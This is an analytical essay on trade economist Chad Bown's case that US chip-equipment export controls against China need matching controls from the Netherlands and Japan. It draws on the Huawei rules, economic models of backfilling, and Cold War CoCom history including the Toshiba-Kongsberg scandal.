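# Chad Bown on coordinating chip export controls with the Netherlands and Japan

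## Why US chip controls depend on foreign suppliers: the lesson of 2019 and 2020

Chad P. Bown is a trade economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a research institute in Washington, and the host of *Trade Talks*, a podcast on trade policy. He argues that US restrictions on selling chip-making equipment to China will fail unless the other main supplier countries, above all the Netherlands and Japan, adopt them too. Bown's *Curriculum Vita* (2026) also lists several years at the World Bank and two US government posts, as a senior economist at the White House Council of Economic Advisers in 2010 and 2011 and as chief economist of the State Department from January 2024 to January 2025. He set out his argument in writings from 2020 and January 2023, before he joined the State Department.

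An export control is a government rule that bans the sale of an item abroad or requires a licence, which the government can refuse to grant. The hard cases mostly concern dual-use items, which are products or technologies with both civilian and military uses. Some US controls apply to the item itself. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China Current Policies and Trends*, from CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, describes lists that cover certain materials, software and technical data for chip-making. A US employer needs a licence even to show the controlled data to a Chinese employee. Other controls apply to the use or the buyer. The best known of these is the Entity List, which names foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence.

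Chips are awkward dual-use items because the same industry supplies them for both household appliances and missiles. *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang 2024) lists advanced weapons and artificial intelligence among the uses of chips, alongside cars and phone networks, and notes that the most powerful language models need the latest graphics processors. It also points to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which encourages Chinese companies to share technology with the armed forces. That policy makes it hard for US officials to treat any sale to a Chinese technology firm as purely civilian. Brookings (2024) describes the resulting worry in Washington that the growing skill of Chinese firms would be used for intelligence gathering or to build military strength against the US and its allies.

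### Who makes chips, and who makes the machines

Few companies now take a chip from design to finished product. Intel and Samsung still design and manufacture their own, but Nvidia, Qualcomm and Apple only design theirs. These "fabless" firms, which own no fabrication plants, send their designs to foundries, factories that make chips under contract. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Designers use specialised software from a few suppliers, chiefly the American companies Cadence and Synopsys and the German-owned Siemens EDA. Other firms, mostly in Asia, cut the finished silicon wafers into chips and package them.

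American companies are strong in chip design and software but much weaker in manufacturing. The US share of world chip-making capacity fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2020, according to figures that Bown and Wang reproduce. TSMC made 92 percent of the most advanced chips, and Samsung made the rest.

Brookings' *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020) estimates that a leading-edge chip factory costs about $20 billion and that equipment can account for as much as 80 percent of the cost of building one. Five companies dominate the supply of this equipment. The factory builds a chip in layers, repeating the same steps for each. A machine first deposits a thin film of material on the silicon wafer, and Applied Materials, of California, leads in deposition. Tokyo Electron, of Japan, specialises in the machines that then coat the film with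 photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. The Dutch company ASML leads in lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns. Lam Research, of California, is strong in etching machines, which cut the pattern into the film. KLA, also Californian, sells the instruments that inspect and measure the result.

Some chipmaking machines are much easier to replace with a rival's than others. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, but Nikon of Japan competes with it in the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) type. Asia Times says Japanese firms are also strong in deposition, etching, inspection and testing. It disputes the common assumption that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are all indispensable, making an exception only for KLA's defect inspection. That may go too far. In four types of equipment, a single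 company holds more than half the world market, according to industry analysts cited by Bown (2020) in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*, and three of those four leaders are American. Factories also tune their processes to particular machines, so switching takes time and spoils wafers even where a rival model exists. Still, a company can hold more than half of a market and have competitors.

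National shares of the equipment market depend on whether one counts by company or by exports. By company, Bown put the three Californian firms at more than 40 percent of the world market, and ASML and Tokyo Electron together at another third. Brookings put the combined share of the United States, the Netherlands and Japan at over 90 percent. In customs data for 2023, Japan and the Netherlands each accounted for 21 percent of world equipment exports, Singapore for 18 percent and the United States for 17 percent (about $20 billion), according to Lotze (2024), *Tracing the Import Sources of Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a briefing from the US International Trade Commission.

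Singapore ranks as high as it does in large part because American companies manufacture there. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* notes that Applied Materials does roughly half of its production in Singapore, so the export figures understate American firms' share of the business. Company shares are a better guide to commercial strength. The United States does not supply most of the world's equipment by either measure, which mattered once Washington began using that equipment as a weapon.

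### The 2019 controls on Huawei

Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment with revenues about as large as Microsoft's, held 27.5 percent of the world market for 5G base stations in 2019. According to Bown, officials feared that Chinese law could compel Huawei to hand over foreign data that crossed its networks, and that poor engineering could leave those networks open to independent hackers. The United States had no large base station maker of its own to promote instead. In January 2019 the Justice Department indicted Huawei for technology theft, money laundering and helping Iran avoid sanctions, all of which the company denied. The indictment gave the Commerce Department the legal grounds to put Huawei and its affiliates on the Entity List in May and August 2019.

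The United States wanted to cut off the supply of parts for Huawei's base stations so that customers would turn to Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung. American firms could no longer sell chips to Huawei without a licence, and they could no longer supply design software to HiSilicon, the Huawei subsidiary that designs its chips.

Bown found the controls both too broad and too narrow. They were too broad because Huawei also made a fifth of the world's smartphones, and the ban stopped American firms from selling it ordinary phone chips that posed no threat to any network. Their narrowness did more damage to the policy, because Huawei could still buy chips from TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. In July 2020 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' lobby, concluded that only three of the more than 50 critical components in a competitive 5G network might run short without American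 supply, and that alternatives to those three were already in use or under development. The association opposed the controls and had a strong incentive to play up the substitutes. The government's decision to write a new rule is better evidence that the old one had failed.

The ban had so little force because US exports made up just 5 percent of China's chip imports, and China bought far more from Taiwan and South Korea. A seller that small has no market power. When it withdraws, the buyer buys from others at much the same price. But the US chip industry did depend on China, earning more than 20 percent of its revenue from Huawei and other Chinese customers.

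The 5 percent figure counts only chips exported from the United States. A Qualcomm chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan reaches China as a Taiwanese export, so the figure understates by a good deal how much American companies mattered to China's supply. It is still close to the right figure for judging the 2019 controls, because those controls left the Taiwanese factories free to keep supplying Huawei.

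### The 2020 rule and the move to equipment

The US government responded in May 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. If HiSilicon orders a chip from TSMC, for example, an ordinary US control does not apply, because a Taiwanese company makes the chip in Taiwan and it never enters the United States. But TSMC makes the chip with American machines from Applied Materials or Lam Research, so under the new rule it needs a US licence to sell the chip to Huawei.

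This is an extraterritorial control, meaning that one country applies it to the conduct of firms in another. In Bown's account, TSMC and Samsung could either keep their access to American machines and give up Huawei, or keep Huawei and equip their factories some other way. US officials were betting that the machines mattered more to them. In August the Commerce Department extended the restrictions by adding 38 more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List. Leopold (2020) reported in *US Tightens Chip Export Screws on Huawei* that this step surprised the US industry.

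The US limits on chips seem to have worked in the short run. In November 2020, Huawei announced that it would sell part of its smartphone business, which Bown read as an implicit admission that the limits had had some effect. But the security argument for the limits was about base stations, not phones.

The May 2020 rule moved the problem of 2019, that foreign firms could supply the same goods, one step up the supply chain. The first controls had failed because Taiwan and South Korea also made chips. The new rule would work only as long as foreign chip factories needed American machines, and the Netherlands and Japan also made machines. Bown reported that US toolmakers saw this at once and worried about substitutes that no US control would cover. Their trade association, SEMI, complained in August 2020 that the rule had already cost $17 million in sales to firms unrelated to Huawei. SEMI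 was arguing for its members, and the sum is trivial for the industry, but the lost sales were to customers the policy was never meant to affect.

In December 2020, Bown left open whether a foreign chipmaker could "design out" American equipment, that is, rebuild its production so as not to need any, and asked how long this would take and at what cost. He had one suggestive case from outside the US–China dispute. In July 2019 Japan announced possible export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, and Japan supplied more than 90 percent of South Korea's imports of two of them. Japan never cut the supply, but within a year a sister company of the chipmaker SK Hynix was mass-producing etching gas and preparing to make photoresist. The threat alone was enough to make customers look for alternatives, but the case is weaker evidence of how quickly chipmakers could replace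 American equipment, because chemicals are surely easier to replace than an etching machine, let alone a lithography system.

In December 2020 the Commerce Department also put SMIC, China's leading foundry, on the Entity List, and the weakness of acting alone was clearer in this case. TSMC had many other customers, so it could drop Huawei in exchange for American machines. SMIC had no such option because it was itself the target, and it would look for equipment from any supplier. A US licence requirement on Lam Research does not in itself stop Tokyo Electron from selling SMIC an etching machine. The trade calls it backfilling when foreign suppliers take over sales that a control forces another country's firms to give up. Backfilling is the typical failure of a unilateral control, which one country applies while rival supplier countries do not. The remedy is a joint control, with matching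 rules in all the main supplier countries.

Bown did not oppose export controls in principle. Earlier the same year, in *Export Controls*, Bown (2020) had accepted that a control can be the best policy available when the export itself is the danger. His December paper was mostly a history that ended with questions, and it did not yet contain a plan for bringing in the Dutch and the Japanese.

### Keeping China dependent

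Bown also asked whether it would have been more rational to keep China "dependent" on American chips. Under this policy, US firms could sell China everything except the most sophisticated chips, while Washington kept its restrictions on chip-making equipment and design software. The US firms would keep their Chinese revenue and could pay for their own research without federal subsidies. Chinese manufacturers, short of foreign machines and software, could not advance to the smaller and faster chips that many of their customers demanded, so China would keep buying the chips it could not make.

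ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank on technology policy, argued that broad limits on AI chips were speeding up China's own chip development by giving Chinese firms a protected market. But it still wanted the US to stay aligned with Japan and the Netherlands on controls for the most advanced equipment.

Bown himself asked whether such a strategy could last amid continuing geopolitical conflict, and there is good reason to doubt it. It assumes that China would tolerate the dependence as long as it could buy chips, but Beijing had set out to end that dependence before the United States imposed any significant restrictions. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a Chinese planning document of September 2015 already contained targets and deadlines for replacing foreign chip-making equipment. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor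 Export Controls* argues that unilateral US controls greatly accelerated the effort. The two findings are compatible because the Chinese government already wanted domestic machines, and the controls gave Chinese factories a commercial reason to want them too. Unrestricted chip sales would have weakened the factories' motive but not the government's.

Selling China most chips while withholding the means of making them would have depended even more on the Dutch and Japanese governments than the policy it was meant to improve on, though Bown did not spell this out in that paper. The strategy would have relied entirely on controlling equipment and software. American firms dominated software, where three suppliers held an estimated 85 percent of the market. But they held less than half of the equipment market, and the one machine that nobody could replace came from ASML.

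## Bown's 2020 economic case for joint controls

Bown set out the economics behind his argument in *Export Controls: America's Other National Security Threat*. He finished it in late April 2020, a few weeks before the Commerce Department issued its foreign direct product rule against Huawei. He analyzed how an export restriction affects buyers and sellers in each country, first assuming that the restricted technology endangers the United States and then assuming that it does not. He did not try to judge which technologies are dangerous.

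### If the export does real harm

Bown uses chip-making equipment as his example and assumes that the United States is a "large" supplier, which to an economist means only that US sales are big enough to affect the world price. If American firms sell fewer machines abroad, the price in the rest of the world rises.

Suppose that selling a machine abroad damages security, for example because the buyer will use it to make chips for missiles. The buyer and seller agree on a price without taking that damage into account. Economists call such harm to others a negative externality, and pollution is the usual example. The standard remedy, which goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou, is to act on the activity that does the harm, which here is exporting. A limit on production would be too broad, because building the machine in California or using it in an American factory hurts nobody. A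 limit on exports stops only the harmful sales, so Bown calls it the "first-best" policy, meaning that no other policy would do better. If each sale does enough damage, the best policy is to ban exports entirely.

Other countries also suffer the damage in this model, so a justified US control benefits them as well. But the reasoning holds only if the control keeps the machine from the buyer. Bown gives the example of jet engines. In February 2020 US officials were considering whether to stop General Electric from selling engines for Chinese airliners. This would have protected someone only if the British government had also refused licences to Rolls-Royce, which could otherwise have filled the orders. It follows, although Bown does not put it this way, that the first-best policy limits the exports of all the suppliers together. One supplier's ban achieves the same result only if nobody else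 can replace its product.

### If there is no harm to prevent

If the United States restricts exports of the machines even though they are harmless, more of them stay at home, so the American price falls and American chipmakers gain. American toolmakers sell less abroad and earn less on each sale at home, and their losses exceed the chipmakers' gains. In the rest of the world, the price rises, which helps toolmakers in Japan or South Korea but hurts chipmakers such as TSMC by a larger amount.

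A government might still choose this policy if it cared more about its chipmakers than its toolmakers. Bown calls this a beggar-thy-neighbour policy because the chipmakers gain at the expense of trading partners.

Whether the country as a whole can gain depends on the form of the restriction. With an export tax, foreign buyers pay more and the government collects revenue, so a large supplier country that imposes a small tax can end up richer than it would be under free trade. A ban raises no revenue because there are no sales to tax. Licensing burdens exporters with compliance costs that resemble a tax, but the government doesn't collect them. Bown therefore adds in his footnotes that neither a ban nor licensing will generally make a large supplier country better off, though both still shift part of the cost onto other countries. The US Constitution forbids export taxes, so the US government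 cannot use the form of restriction that could make the whole country richer.

Bown then adds learning by doing, the tendency of a chipmaker's average cost to fall as it produces more. Cheap machines let American chipmakers expand, which lowers their costs further, while TSMC pays more for its machines, produces less and has rising costs. In effect, the restriction on machines is a hidden aid to the American chip industry. Bown saw the same pattern in China's limits on exports of raw materials, which made those materials cheap for Chinese manufacturers and expensive for their foreign competitors.

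This second half of the model poorly describes what the United States was doing to Huawei. In the model, the United States restricts sales to the whole world, but the real controls singled out Chinese buyers. A Taiwanese or Korean factory that gave up Huawei as a customer could still buy American machines. If anything, toolmakers that had lost orders because of China had a reason to offer other customers better terms. The supposed winners did not want the policy either. The Semiconductor Industry Association applauded President Trump in February 2020 when he tweeted against new restrictions. The model better explains why a foreign government might be suspicious than why Washington acted.

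### Too little control and too much

Cooperation on export controls can fail in two ways. When the danger is real, there will be too little control, because an ally's firms profit by making the sales that another country's controls block. The supplier countries then need an agreement to restrict exports. When there is no danger, there may be too much control, because governments can use security as an excuse to help a favoured industry, and the countries need an agreement not to restrict exports.

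Bown applies the prisoner's dilemma to the misuse of export controls. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. When one country limits its exports and pushes costs onto its partners, the partners do the same in return, which leaves all of them worse off.

Backfilling is another prisoner's dilemma only if both sides prefer joint restraint to unrestricted sales. An ally that thinks the danger is small may prefer to sell even if others promise to hold back. It has to be convinced of the danger or have some other reason to give up the money.

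International trade law deals only with excessive export controls. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid export bans and quotas, with an exception for security. Governments had hardly tested that exception by early 2020, which Bown attributes to the risks of any ruling. If the WTO rejected a government's security claim, critics would accuse it of violating national sovereignty. If it accepted the claim, any government could justify almost any trade barrier in the same way. Governments therefore avoided both making such claims and challenging them. The only case decided by then was Ukraine's challenge to Russian trade barriers. In practice, an ally that doubted an American security claim had no forum in which to contest it.

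### Why allies could not take the danger on trust

An ally has to decide whether Washington is asking it to help prevent a real harm or to help American industry. Bown argues that this is hard because nobody can foresee every use of a technology when it is sold, and because the country requesting the control may be unable to share its evidence without exposing the source. The ally would therefore be giving up sales without being able to verify the danger.

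The Trump administration had also given allies a recent reason for doubt. In March 2018 it began imposing tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, covering nearly $50 billion of imports, arguing that these imports threatened national security. Most of them came from Canada, NATO allies in western Europe, Japan and South Korea. In May it opened a similar investigation into $350 billion of imported cars and parts, and Trump repeatedly threatened the European Union and Japan with further tariffs. The United States had thus cited national security against imports from the Netherlands and Japan, whose help it would need on chip-making equipment.

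A foreign official could also reasonably conclude from the handling of ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, that American security controls were negotiable in trade talks. In April 2018 the Commerce Department cut ZTE off from American goods because the company had broken the terms of a settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. Trump overruled the department the next month, during his trade talks with China, and complained of "too many jobs in China lost".

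Bown infers the allies' suspicion from these events and does not quote a Dutch or Japanese official who expressed it. The inference is fair, but an ally can also refuse simply because its companies want the business. In that case, a better American record on steel would not have changed its decision.

### What an ally gives up: a worked example

A hypothetical example, not Bown's, shows how much an ally can sacrifice by joining American controls. China buys $4 billion of machines a year from American firms and $3 billion from an ally's firms. If the United States bans its own sales, the ally's firms can replace $3 billion of the lost American machines, which raises their sales to $6 billion a year. The ally would give up that $6 billion by imposing the same ban.

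| | No control | US-only ban | Joint control |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sales to China | $4 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Ally's sales to China | $3 billion | $6 billion | $0 |
| Machines China receives | $7 billion | $6 billion | $0 |

Under the US-only ban, American firms lose $4 billion in sales, but China loses only $1 billion of machines because it buys the other $3 billion from the ally. If the ally joins, China loses all $7 billion, and the ally goes from gaining $3 billion in sales to losing $3 billion. If losses are measured in sales, the ally will join only if it values the added security at more than $6 billion.

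The ally joins only if the added security is worth more to it than *a* + *b*, where *a* is its original sales and *b* is the sales it can backfill. In the example both are $3 billion. If its firms could backfill only $1 billion, China would lose $3 billion of machines under the US-only ban, and the ally's threshold would fall to $4 billion. So the easier it is to replace American machines, the less a unilateral control achieves and the more the ally must give up by joining.

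Sales overstate the loss, because a firm that does not build a machine also saves the cost of building it. If the ally's firms earned 30 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, the threshold would be $1.8 billion instead of $6 billion. Chinese retaliation would raise the threshold. The example also leaves out any machines that Chinese firms learn to make themselves.

American firms lose the same $4 billion from Chinese customers whether the United States imposes controls alone or jointly. Joint controls achieve more for that loss, and they keep foreign competitors from using the revenue from those customers to grow.

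### The cost of acting alone

That last point matters because chip companies pay for research out of their sales. Bown relied here on a March 2020 study by two Boston Consulting Group consultants, *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (Varas and Varadarajan 2020). They divided the chip market into 32 product lines and estimated how much of China's demand non-American suppliers could meet. They found established alternatives to American suppliers for about 73 percent of that demand.

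They then compared two scenarios with the industry's 2018 revenue of $226 billion. If the United States kept its existing restrictions on Huawei and other listed companies, American chip firms would lose $36 billion a year, or 16 percent. If it banned all chip sales to Chinese customers, they would lose $83 billion, or 37 percent. Most of the first loss would come within two or three years, and most of the second would come almost immediately.

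American chip companies usually spend 17 to 20 percent of their revenue on research and development. If they kept that ratio after a complete ban, their research spending would fall by about 30 percent. Less research would weaken their products and lose them customers outside China as well, and the lower sales would reduce research spending further. This loop accounts for $25 billion of the $83 billion. Varas and Varadarajan expected South Korea to overtake the United States as the leading chip supplier within a few years, and thought China might do so in the long run.

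The Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned the study, although the Boston Consulting Group took full responsibility for its results. The association wanted fewer restrictions, so large estimated losses suited it. The logic of the loop is sound, but the size of the numbers depends on some generous assumptions. In the milder scenario, more than half of the $36 billion loss comes from Chinese companies that face no ban but switch suppliers as a precaution. The higher estimate for the cut in research after a complete ban, 60 percent instead of 30, depends on the assumption that managers would sacrifice research to protect shareholder returns.

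The study is also difficult to use in support of Bown's case. He presented it as a picture of what would happen if foreign companies turned away from American equipment, but Varas and Varadarajan modelled sales of chips, not of machines. They assumed that Asian and European chipmakers would keep full access to American equipment and remain free to supply China. Their numbers therefore describe the cost of a unilateral control on chips, not what a joint control on machines would cost or save. Their forecast does show the damage that backfilling would do. After a complete ban, the American share of the world chip market would fall by 18 percentage points, and companies outside China would gain 11 of them.

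The evidence from 2020 on equipment itself was thin. SEMI's figure of $17 million in lost sales comes from comments it filed in July, only two months after the new rule, which is too early to show the lasting effect. SEMI feared that customers would see American suppliers as unreliable, and it made the same argument that lost revenue means less research. It had a settled position to defend, since it had already warned against the planned rule in March, before any sales were lost.

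Opposition to unilateral controls also came from outside the industry. CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank on security policy, advised the United States to use controls stricter than those of other producers "sparingly", especially for products that buyers can easily get elsewhere. Later research gives some support to the industry's complaint. Crosignani, Silva and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, concluded that export controls impose significant costs on the American firms whose technology they are supposed to protect. Some of those costs may be temporary. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a study of US mutual funds, found that the share prices of affected suppliers fell and later recovered. The recovery may only mean that investors had stopped selling, so it does not prove that the firms regained their lost business.

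ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) gives a newer estimate, but it also draws on the Boston Consulting Group's work, so it does not independently confirm the 2020 figures. It assumes that US controls will eventually cover all chips and that American firms will lose all their revenue from China.

Bown also worried about a cost not included in these totals. Economists had found that firms invest and export less when they are uncertain about future tariffs. He expected uncertainty about export controls to have a similar effect, because a company may put off research if it does not know whether it will be allowed to sell the result.

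### What the 2018 law requires

Congress had already accepted much of this reasoning. Casey (2023) writes in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a Congressional Research Service report, that lawmakers, like Bown, wanted coordination with allies to stop buyers from getting the same goods elsewhere and to stop foreign competitors from gaining an advantage over American exporters.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, now part of *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, puts both of them into law. Congress declared that multilateral controls, which several countries adopt together, are the most effective. It added that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources are generally less effective, and that the government should use them only to protect specific security and foreign policy interests. The president must seek other governments' cooperation, and officials must keep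 checking whether the controls are harming American technological leadership, which Congress tied to American firms' ability to compete in world markets.

None of this forbids a unilateral control. The closest thing to a deadline applies to "emerging and foundational technologies", which the Act requires the government to identify and control. The Secretary of State must propose each of these technologies to the relevant international export control group. If the group has not added the technology to its list within three years of the proposal, the head of the responsible US agency "may determine whether national security concerns warrant the continuation of unilateral export controls".

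Bown wrote in the body of his paper that the government should drop a control that other countries had not adopted within three years. The law, which he quotes correctly in a footnote, is weaker. Under the U.S. Code, the agency head may review the control but does not have to, and can keep it after a review. The clause also covers only technologies that officials have identified through the process the law sets out. The Commerce Department had always had the power to impose unilateral controls, as the law firm Akin Gump notes in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*. The three-year clause did not apply to the Huawei restrictions because they rested on the Entity List.

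From 1969, U.S. export control law required the president to consider whether foreign suppliers offered the same goods. By 1988, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), it barred unilateral national security controls unless the government found that no foreign supplier had the item. Under that rule, officials would have had to show that neither Tokyo Electron nor ASML could supply a replacement for an American machine before they kept a unilateral control on it. The 2018 Act lets them keep the control even if a foreign replacement is on sale, provided they judge that national security requires it.

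## What Bown took from CoCom and what he proposed in January 2023

The US Commerce Department had already blacklisted individual Chinese companies such as Huawei and SMIC, but on 7 October 2022 it restricted sales to China's whole advanced chip industry. The new rules cut Chinese chipmakers off from the American equipment and services they needed to make high-end chips. They also limited China's access to powerful finished chips and supercomputer technology. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* describes the rules as the most expansive export control action in decades. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability*, a scholarly note on the rules, reports that the department cited the use of artificial intelligence in surveillance and in military work such as planning operations and designing weapons.

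In *The Return of Export Controls*, published in *Foreign Affairs* on 24 January, Bown (2023) objected that the United States had imposed its chip export controls alone. The Biden administration had tried and failed to bring in the Dutch and Japanese governments. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could therefore replace American suppliers, so American companies would lose sales and China would still get its machines.

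Switching machines takes time, and Bown conceded that the ban would have some effect. But he argued that the United States could not protect its security this way for long.

Days after the article appeared, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an agreement. ECFR's *The power of control* notes that they held no press conference and issued no joint statement. Bown's complaint that the United States had acted alone was therefore soon out of date, and acting first may even have helped bring the agreement about. His explanation of why such agreements are hard to reach and enforce, which he drew mostly from the Cold War, has lasted better.

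### The case for a common policy in 2021

Bown had been calling for a common policy since the first months of the Biden administration. By July 2021 President Biden had agreed with Japan, South Korea and the European Union to cooperate on chips. In *The Missing Chips*, Bown (2021) wanted them to settle the details. The partners would have to accept that China posed a threat and enforce the same export limits on their own firms.

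Bown did not think the United States could rely on the foreign direct product rule for long. Elected leaders abroad would face complaints at home if they ceded sovereignty to Washington at their companies' expense. European firms already suspected that the Trump administration had designed its controls to help their American competitors. He also now expected foreign chipmakers to replace their American machines, which would end US leverage over them.

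Two of his 2021 suggestions were more specific than anything in the later article. He favoured tighter limits on fewer technologies because enforcement across several countries is difficult. He also expected China to retaliate against countries that joined, which would cost their chip firms some of the revenue that pays for research. To soften the loss, he suggested that the partner governments jointly fund a research consortium for their firms. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States had each run such a consortium nationally.

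### How CoCom worked

The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to restrict sales to communist countries. It began in secret in 1949 and had no treaty, so its decisions were not legally binding. Michael Mastanduno, a scholar of the committee, told the Texas National Security Review (2025) that its members arranged to meet weekly. They kept the arrangement quiet partly because European governments did not want to discriminate openly against Soviet trade.

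CoCom kept three lists. Members banned exports of anything on the munitions and atomic energy lists. The third, the International List, covered dual-use items, which a company could still export if it obtained a licence. Bown points out that each member had a veto, because adding a product required every member's consent.

Members could also ask for exceptions. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, report that these ran into the thousands each year during the 1970s, when relations with Moscow were warmer. The United States asked for them too. The Nixon administration let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of their missiles.

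In Bown's account, the veto caused little trouble at first because the allies depended on the Marshall Plan and other American aid. Europe and Japan were still rebuilding, and CoCom's control list mostly reflected American wishes. By the 1980s the allies had leading manufacturers and wanted a shorter list, while the United States wanted a longer one. The allies suspected that American officials were wording the list to restrict European and Japanese products but not American ones. The Europeans also had more to lose because they were close to the Soviet bloc.

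Lind and Mastanduno judge that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, after its members had settled on a narrow list of militarily important goods. The Marshall Plan had ended in the early 1950s, so American leverage cannot be the whole explanation. CoCom's experience with a narrow list supports Bown's 2021 advice to control fewer technologies more tightly. It is also mildly encouraging for a coalition on chip-making equipment, since the United States no longer has a Marshall Plan to offer.

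Much Western technology reached the Soviet Union despite joint controls. Lind and Mastanduno cite a US Defense Department estimate, based on papers from a Soviet defector, that the American lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. The Soviet Union stole technology on a large scale but struggled to use it in its factories. Chinese firms are much better at using foreign technology. Bown concluded from the history of export controls that uncoordinated efforts are futile. The CoCom record is consistent with that, but it also suggests that coordinated controls only delay a rival's progress.

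### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the 1988 law

Bown's main example of failed enforcement began in 1981, when a Soviet importer working with KGB agents approached Toshiba's machine tool business. The Soviet navy wanted machines that could cut and polish large pieces of metal into quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba agreed to supply the machines, and Kongsberg, a defence company owned by the Norwegian state, calibrated them. The case resembles the chip dispute more closely than most Cold War scandals do because the forbidden export was a machine for making a military part, not the part itself.

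Toshiba had previously refused to sell to the Soviets. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment in breach of CoCom's rules. This was backfilling inside the coalition, where a company that obeyed the rules lost the order to one that did not, and then had less reason to keep obeying them. The French government later defended its sale partly by arguing that CoCom "did not work very well".

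After the story broke in 1987, members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Toshiba apologised in full-page newspaper advertisements. Investigators found that Kongsberg's dealings went back to the early 1970s, and that British, French, German and Italian toolmakers had joined it in selling the Soviets equipment with possible military uses. The governments of those four countries investigated their own companies and found more violations.

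The Japanese courts fined Toshiba $15,000. Bown compares the fine with the corporation's annual revenue of $17 billion, but the price of the machines is a better comparison. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) puts that price at $17 million. The fine was less than a tenth of one percent of the sale, so even a company certain of being caught would have made money.

Bown cites one estimate that the United States would have to spend $8 billion on new ways to track submarines, about 470 times the value of the sale. In his 2020 paper, he had mentioned only hundreds of millions of dollars in extra military funding, so the figure is very uncertain. On either estimate, the damage was many times what the seller earned, and in Bown's economic model a complete ban is the best policy in that situation.

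The scandal interrupted an attempt to loosen American controls. In January 1987 President Reagan had proposed making them less restrictive relative to those of Europe and Japan, and the House of Representatives passed a first bill in April. The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act, which Reagan signed in August 1988, kept part of that plan. It set up a process to remove many controls that only the United States applied and made licences cheaper and easier to get.

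The Act also let the United States punish foreign companies for breaking CoCom's rules. It could ban their products from the American market or from government purchasing. The attorney general could sue them for whatever sum the secretary of defense thought necessary to restore US military preparedness. Congress punished Toshiba and Kongsberg only mildly because the American armed forces used their products, including Kongsberg's Penguin missiles.

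Bown saw a danger in these penalties. CoCom was voluntary, and every member could veto a new entry on the list. The more an ally's companies stood to lose from a violation, the less willing the ally would be to list a new product. According to Bown, when the Reagan administration resisted tougher sanctions in Congress, it feared that allies might leave CoCom.

In an invented example, an ally would give up $6 billion of sales a year by joining a control, and it sees a one-in-ten chance each year that one of its firms will break the rule and owe $8 billion in damages. That adds $0.8 billion a year in expected damages, so the ally joins only if the added security is worth more than $6.8 billion a year. Very weak penalties also discourage allies from joining, because other members' firms will cheat and the ally will get less security for its sacrifice. The best penalty lies somewhere between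 the Japanese fine and the American lawsuit, but nobody learned where. The Berlin Wall fell the next year, and CoCom's members disbanded it in 1994.

### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement would not do

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, has 42 members and a list of dual-use items, but each government decides whether to approve a sale. Its founders wanted to keep weapons and sensitive technology away from rogue states and terrorists. They named no target countries and admitted Russia as a member.

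Wassenaar adds items to its list only by unanimous consent, as CoCom did. CoCom's members had a common adversary, but the rule weakens Wassenaar because it gives a veto to Russia, which many other members now treat as an adversary. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and 37 other governments restricted high-tech exports to it. Lind and Mastanduno write that Russia has obstructed updates to the list and used the exchange of information to gather intelligence.

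Bown had described other problems with Wassenaar in 2020. The number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so a product may be widely available before 42 governments agree to control it. Wassenaar also calls for a "clear and objective specification" of each item, while American officials were considering controls on whole fields such as artificial intelligence. And because Wassenaar does not target China, the United States would have to negotiate separately with the other main suppliers.

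Another Wassenaar criterion discourages controls on items that are already available from countries outside the arrangement, which include China. A type of machine that a Chinese firm learned to build would become harder to list, even if the Chinese version was worse.

### What Bown asked for

Bown's first demand in January 2023 was that the United States and its allies harmonise and enforce export controls like those of October 2022. The Toshiba case explains the demand for enforcement. Japan, Norway and France had all accepted CoCom's rules, but their companies broke them with little fear of punishment.

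To get that far, Washington would have to persuade its allies that the joint harm from inaction would exceed the economic losses from the controls. This is necessary but may not be enough, because each government weighs its own gains and losses. Suppose an ally's participation would add security worth $10 billion to the United States and $2 billion to the ally, but cost the ally $6 billion in sales. Together the two countries would gain $6 billion, but the ally would lose $4 billion and have good reason to refuse. More evidence about the danger would help only if the ally had underestimated its own share of it. Otherwise, someone would have to compensate the ally for its loss.

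Bown also thought that the allies might need new arrangements for gathering and sharing intelligence. Most of it would come from the United States, but he wanted the allies to help stop American officials "from seeing threats that are not there". This would help with the suspicion he had described in 2020, but governments would still be reluctant to expose their sources. Sharing would be easier among a small group of close allies than in a forum that included Russia.

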